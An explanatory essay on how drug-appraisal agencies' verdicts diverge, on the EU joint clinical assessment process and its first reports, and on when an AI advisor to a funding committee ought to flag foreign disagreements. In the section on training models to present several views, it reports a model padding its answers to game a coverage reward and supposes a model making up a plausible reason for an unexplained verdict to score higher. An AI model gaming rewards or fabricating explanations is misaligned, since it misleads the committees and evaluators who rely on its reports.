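| **Unexplained** | F also refused the drug. It has a threshold of £40,000 and no severity weight, so its published rules imply approval. The price it considered is secret. |

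To pass, the drug must have an expected gain of at least £54,000 ÷ (1.2 × £35,000) ≈ 1.29 QALYs, which requires at least about a 59% chance of longer life.

The committee can ignore most of these disagreements. B, C and D each reached the verdict that their declared values imply, so neither B's approval nor D's refusal should change the committee's confidence. E's refusal matters more because, if agency A has no rule about unproven survival gains, its committee must decide how much proof to demand. E's standard would raise the weighted ratio to about £64,000. F may have faced a higher price, noticed a safety problem or made an error, so somebody should ask F for its reasons.

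### The EU's joint clinical assessment

The EU makes a similar division, assessing the clinical evidence jointly but leaving each member state to judge a drug's value. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) applies these joint clinical assessments first to new cancer drugs and advanced therapies such as gene therapies. It will extend them to other drugs for rare diseases in 2028 and to most other new drugs in 2030.

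An assessment has five main steps:

1. **Draft questions.** A group of national representatives appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different countries, who propose what the assessment should cover. Each question specifies a group of patients, the drug, a comparator and the outcomes to measure. Specialists call this a PICO (population, intervention, comparator, outcomes).
2. **National needs.** Each country's representatives consult their own authorities and stakeholders, then state what their system needs, such as a comparison with the treatment its doctors normally use. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1381* (2024), the aim is to cover these needs with as few sets of questions as possible.
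3. **One dossier.** The company submits its evidence once, and countries may not ask for the same data again.
4. **The report.** The assessors describe the drug's effects relative to each comparator and how certain those effects are. Patients and clinical experts can comment on the draft. The company can point out factual errors but may not comment on the results.
5. **Endorsement.** The group tries to reach consensus. If it fails, the report includes the dissenting scientific opinions and the grounds for them.

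The assessors are not allowed to rank the outcomes, say which patients should receive the drug or draw a conclusion about its overall added benefit, because the EU's treaties leave health policy and spending to member states. Countries must give the report "due consideration" and attach it to their own assessment, but it does not bind them. They can also run further analyses with other comparators or methods. Within 30 days of finishing their own assessment, they must tell the group how they used the report, and the Commission must publish a summary of this each year.

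This arrangement avoids averaging where it would do the most harm, in the choice of comparator. Two countries with different standard treatments can each get an answer to their own question, whereas a compromise comparator might suit neither.

### The first reports

The first report covers tovorafenib (Ojemda), a drug for a slow-growing brain tumour in children. Its main trial had no comparison group, and the cohort most important for the licence had 77 patients. *Access in all areas* (2026), a commentary in the Journal of Comparative Effectiveness Research, describes what the Irish and German assessors could do with this evidence.

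The scope contained eight questions about three groups of patients. The company submitted comparisons for only two, and the assessors accepted one, against a combination of two older drugs, dabrafenib and trametinib. No trial had compared these treatments directly, so the company reweighted its own patients to resemble those in a small study of the older drugs. Reweighting loses information, which statisticians measure with the effective sample size:

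effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights

After reweighting, the 12 tovorafenib patients had an effective sample size of 5.81, so they provided about as much information as six equally weighted patients.

The comparison included no estimate for overall survival and no data on quality of life. The only statistically significant result, on how long patients lived without their tumour growing, favoured the older drugs. But the evidence was too weak to show that tovorafenib was worse, and the assessors left each country to decide how to interpret the results.

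Two lung cancer reports followed in July 2026. According to pharmaphorum's *The EU Joint Clinical Assessment in practice*, the Zepzelca report covered only one question, which a randomised trial had addressed directly. The Imdylltra report covered seven, partly because countries differed on when patients should have platinum chemotherapy again. The number of questions therefore partly reflects real differences in medical practice.

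### How countries have used them

There are few national decisions to judge by. By the end of June 2026, member states had started 18 joint assessments, completed one and discontinued three (Barbuto, 2026, *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation*).

Germany was late to use its first joint report. The European Commission's *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026) records that the coordination group endorsed the report on 30 April, but the Commission did not publish it until 9 June. Germany had begun its own assessment on 15 May. G-BA's *Nutzenbewertung von Arzneimitteln mit neuen Wirkstoffen nach § 35a SGB V* (2026), published in August, explains that German rules therefore prevented the G-BA from considering the report at that stage. The G-BA's assessment relied on the single trial.

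pharmaphorum describes the German assessors as rejecting the indirect comparison with the older drugs. They did exclude it, but the company had offered it to Germany only as background and had not based its claim of added benefit on it. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence of a methodological dispute between Germany and the joint assessors.

In its final decision in November, the G-BA took the joint report into account and found that it could not quantify the extent of the added benefit (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Arzneimittelbewertung*, 2026). It could not have found that there was no added benefit, because German law treats the added benefit of a licensed drug for a rare disease as proven until annual sales exceed €30 million. An agency in a country without such a rule could read the same report and conclude that nobody had shown any benefit over existing treatment. That would be a principled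 difference, and a flag could explain it in one sentence.

Ireland moved faster with Itvisma, a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy. NCPE's *First National Assessment of a drug with an EU Joint Clinical Assessment* reports that Irish assessors completed a national review using the joint report's estimates of relative effectiveness before that report was published. France, by contrast, granted some patients early access to Imdylltra before the joint report on it was final. A country's procedures, as well as its values, therefore affect when it uses a joint report.

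### Whether the evidence separates from the values

The division works well for values that agencies apply after the evidence has been assessed. The joint assessors did not need a threshold, a severity weight or Germany's rule on rare diseases to describe tovorafenib's effects.

It works less well for evidence standards. The company's other comparison, with trametinib alone, relied on a study reported only in conference abstracts. The coordination group's guidance excludes such studies. The company asked for an exception because the disease is so rare, and the assessors refused. The exclusion made little difference in this case, because the abstracts gave only the patients' ages and the comparison could not adjust for anything else. But Scotland's agency, for example, openly accepts more uncertainty about drugs for rare diseases. A single European rule about admissible evidence partly decides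 how much uncertainty every member state will accept.

According to Becaris Publishing, the assessors also excluded results from tovorafenib's own trial if they did not compare the drug with another treatment. Excluding them is reasonable in a report on relative effects, but the G-BA based its August assessment on those same results, because for rare diseases it judges the extent of the benefit from the studies that supported the licence.

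Any rule for excluding evidence involves inductive risk, since it makes one kind of mistake less likely and another more likely. Under the regulation, countries that disagree with such a rule can run their own analyses, but a dissenting opinion in the joint report must rest on scientific grounds. A country that thinks the standard is too strict for rare childhood cancers may therefore have no way to record that objection in the report.

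An advisor can handle this better by reporting the result with and without the disputed evidence and naming the agencies that use each standard. Facts and values don't separate completely, but the committee can then see where they mix.

### Training models to present several views

Most work on training language models to present several defensible views concerns everyday moral and political questions. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained small models to do this without a specific request. They started with a collection of social situations, each with at least five different views on it. For each situation, the model wrote a list of views and a summary, and a second program matched the list against the reference views, using each reference only once. The model's reward had three parts:

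- **Coverage**, worth up to 1.5 points, depended on the share of reference views that the model matched.
- **Uniqueness**, worth up to 0.3 points, depended on the share of the model's own views that were distinct from one another.
- **Format**, worth up to 0.2 points, depended on whether the answer followed the required layout.

If there are five reference views and the model lists four, and two of those four are near-duplicates while three match a reference view, coverage is 3/5 and uniqueness is 3/4.

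The table compares models on two tests. The researchers' own test measures how strongly the answers imply the reference views, on a scale up to 100. The second test, an outside benchmark, measures how well the answers represent people's views, on a scale up to 1.

| Model | Researchers' test | Outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, asked for several views** | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| **Qwen3-8B after training, not asked** | 47.2 | 0.428 |
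| **GPT-5.4, asked for several views** | 39.2 | 0.441 |

Training clearly helped. But the small model beat GPT-5.4 only on the test that resembled its training data, so some of its lead probably came from learning what that dataset's answers look like.

When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for uniqueness, one of the models raised its coverage by writing longer and longer answers. With the reward in place, the length stabilised. A developer who rewarded an advisor for mentioning every foreign verdict could expect similar padding.

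The larger problem for drug appraisal is that coverage does not measure whether a view is principled. In the invented example, D refused the drug because of its threshold, and nobody knows why F refused it. A model that made up a respectable reason for F's refusal could score as well as one that left it unexplained, and could score better if the made-up reason matched a reference view. A language model generated the reference views and people reviewed them, but Fu and colleagues warn that these views may favour the values of majority groups.

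Wu and Bodhwani make a similar distinction in their survey of 70 works, pointing out that a diverse answer can include views that nobody in the relevant population supports. Only four of the works that met their strictest criteria dealt with presenting a range of views, and none used particular countries' views as its reference.

A better test for an advisor would use invented agencies. Researchers could write rules for each agency, generate verdicts from those rules and then reverse 10% of the verdicts at random. A good advisor would trace most verdicts to the right rule and report the reversed ones as unexplained. Unlike a coverage score, this test would penalise a model for offering a principle to explain the random reversals.

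### The costs of flagging

The simplest policy, flagging every drug on which any other agency disagrees, would flag most drugs, and the committee would probably stop reading the flags. Doctors already dismiss most of the drug interaction warnings they get from hospital prescribing software. Suppose the advisor checks five foreign agencies, each of which disagrees with the advisor's own agency on 40% of drugs. If the disagreements were independent, at least one agency would disagree on 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92% of drugs. Real verdicts are correlated, so the true share would be lower, but still more than half.

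Flags can also create false balance. Suppose all five foreign agencies share the home agency's settled view, and each departs from it by chance on 5% to 11% of drugs. At least one of them will then dissent on 23% to 44% of drugs. Treating each lone dissent as an established opposing view would suggest a controversy that doesn't exist. It helps to report how many agencies are on each side, but a committee also needs to know whether the dissenting agency's rules explain its decision.

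Delay can harm people's health. If the committee pauses to investigate a disagreement, patients wait for a drug that is probably worth funding. The harm is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients who would have benefited.

Finally, companies could use a flag to press for approval by quoting the most generous country. They already know which countries pay for their drugs, but a list in the agency's own document carries more authority. Companies also choose where to apply first. If three of eight agencies would fund a drug and the company applies to those three first, the fourth agency's advisor will report unanimous support. The flag should therefore name the countries where the company has not yet applied, and give the rule and any known price behind each approval. Keeping the flag secret instead would be worse, because patients and companies could not challenge reasoning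 they never saw.

### A rule for when to flag

These costs suggest that the committee should see a disagreement only if it could change the decision in front of it. An advisor could apply this rule as follows:

1. **Open questions.** Where the jurisdiction's own rules leave a question open, the advisor recalculates the draft verdict with the other agency's answer. If the verdict changes, the advisor flags the disagreement to the committee.
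2. **Settled values.** Where the disagreement comes from a value that the jurisdiction has declared, the advisor records it in an appendix.
3. **Unexplained verdicts.** The advisor's staff ask the other agency for its reasons. The committee hears about it if the answer raises an open question, or if two or more agencies have reached the same unexplained verdict.

Flagging a disagreement only when at least two foreign agencies dissent filters out much of the noise. If all five foreign agencies share the home agency's view and err independently at the same rates as before, two or more will dissent on only about 2% to 10% of drugs.

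Past cases give a rough test of the rule:

| Case | Disagreement | Would it change the verdict? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Enhertu, England, 2024** | Scotland had kept end-of-life criteria | Possibly, but England had replaced its own end-of-life rule | Appendix |
| **Enhertu, England, 2024** | Scotland's main estimate used the company's survival forecast | Probably, since the company's assumptions gave a ratio below £30,000 | Flag |
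| **Tepotinib, England** | Canada's agency thought the advantage over standard care was unproven | Yes, if England had no rule that settled the point | Flag |
| **Lecanemab, England, 2025** | Germany required separate proof for each patient group | No, because England was already refusing the drug | Appendix |

The rule separates the Enhertu disputes sensibly. The public argument was mostly about the severity class, which the committee could not change, but the committee could reconsider the survival forecast.

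Lecanemab shows that the advisor must also test assumptions in combination. According to NICE staff, changing the infusion cost alone would not have made the drug's ratio acceptable, so an advisor that tested only that cost would not have flagged the disagreement. But the company's assumptions together cut the committee's ratio by about two-thirds, an effect the advisor could have missed by changing one assumption at a time.

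This test benefits from hindsight, because the committees' papers had already identified the important assumptions. In a fairer test, the advisor would write its flags before each meeting, and evaluators would count how many led the committee to change an assumption or a verdict. The advisor's own uncertainty could also prompt a closer look, since the simulated Canadian committee made most of its errors when its vote was not strong.

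The number of flags would depend on how many drugs are close to the threshold. NICE expected its recent threshold increase to change few verdicts, which suggests that small differences would rarely trigger a flag. Disputes over survival would trigger flags more often, because a different forecast can have a much larger effect. Companies that price their drugs just below the threshold would also increase the number of flags.

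A flag does not always justify a delay. The committee should wait only if:

chance of preventing a wrong verdict × health that the wrong verdict would cost > health lost by waiting

Suppose 500 patients a year would receive the invented lung drug. There is a 20% chance that better lung function doesn't extend life, in which case each patient gains 0.84 QALYs after the severity weight while other patients lose 1.54, a net loss of 0.70. The expected loss from this possibility is about 70 QALYs a year. Waiting a month loses about 11 QALYs, because the drug is still worth funding on average, so a one-month inquiry is worthwhile if it has at least a 15% chance of revealing a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed in the first year. Asking agency E for its analysis might meet that standard, but a month is too short for a new survival trial. If no quick inquiry would help, the committee should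 decide on time and could require the company to collect survival data.

Under this rule, the advisor deliberately never interrupts a committee to suggest that the country's declared values are wrong, even when most other countries disagree with them. The agency could use the appendices for that purpose, by tallying them once a year and publishing the result. If ten of the year's refusals would have been approvals under a severity weight that most other countries use, the people entitled to change the weight would have a concrete reason to reconsider it.
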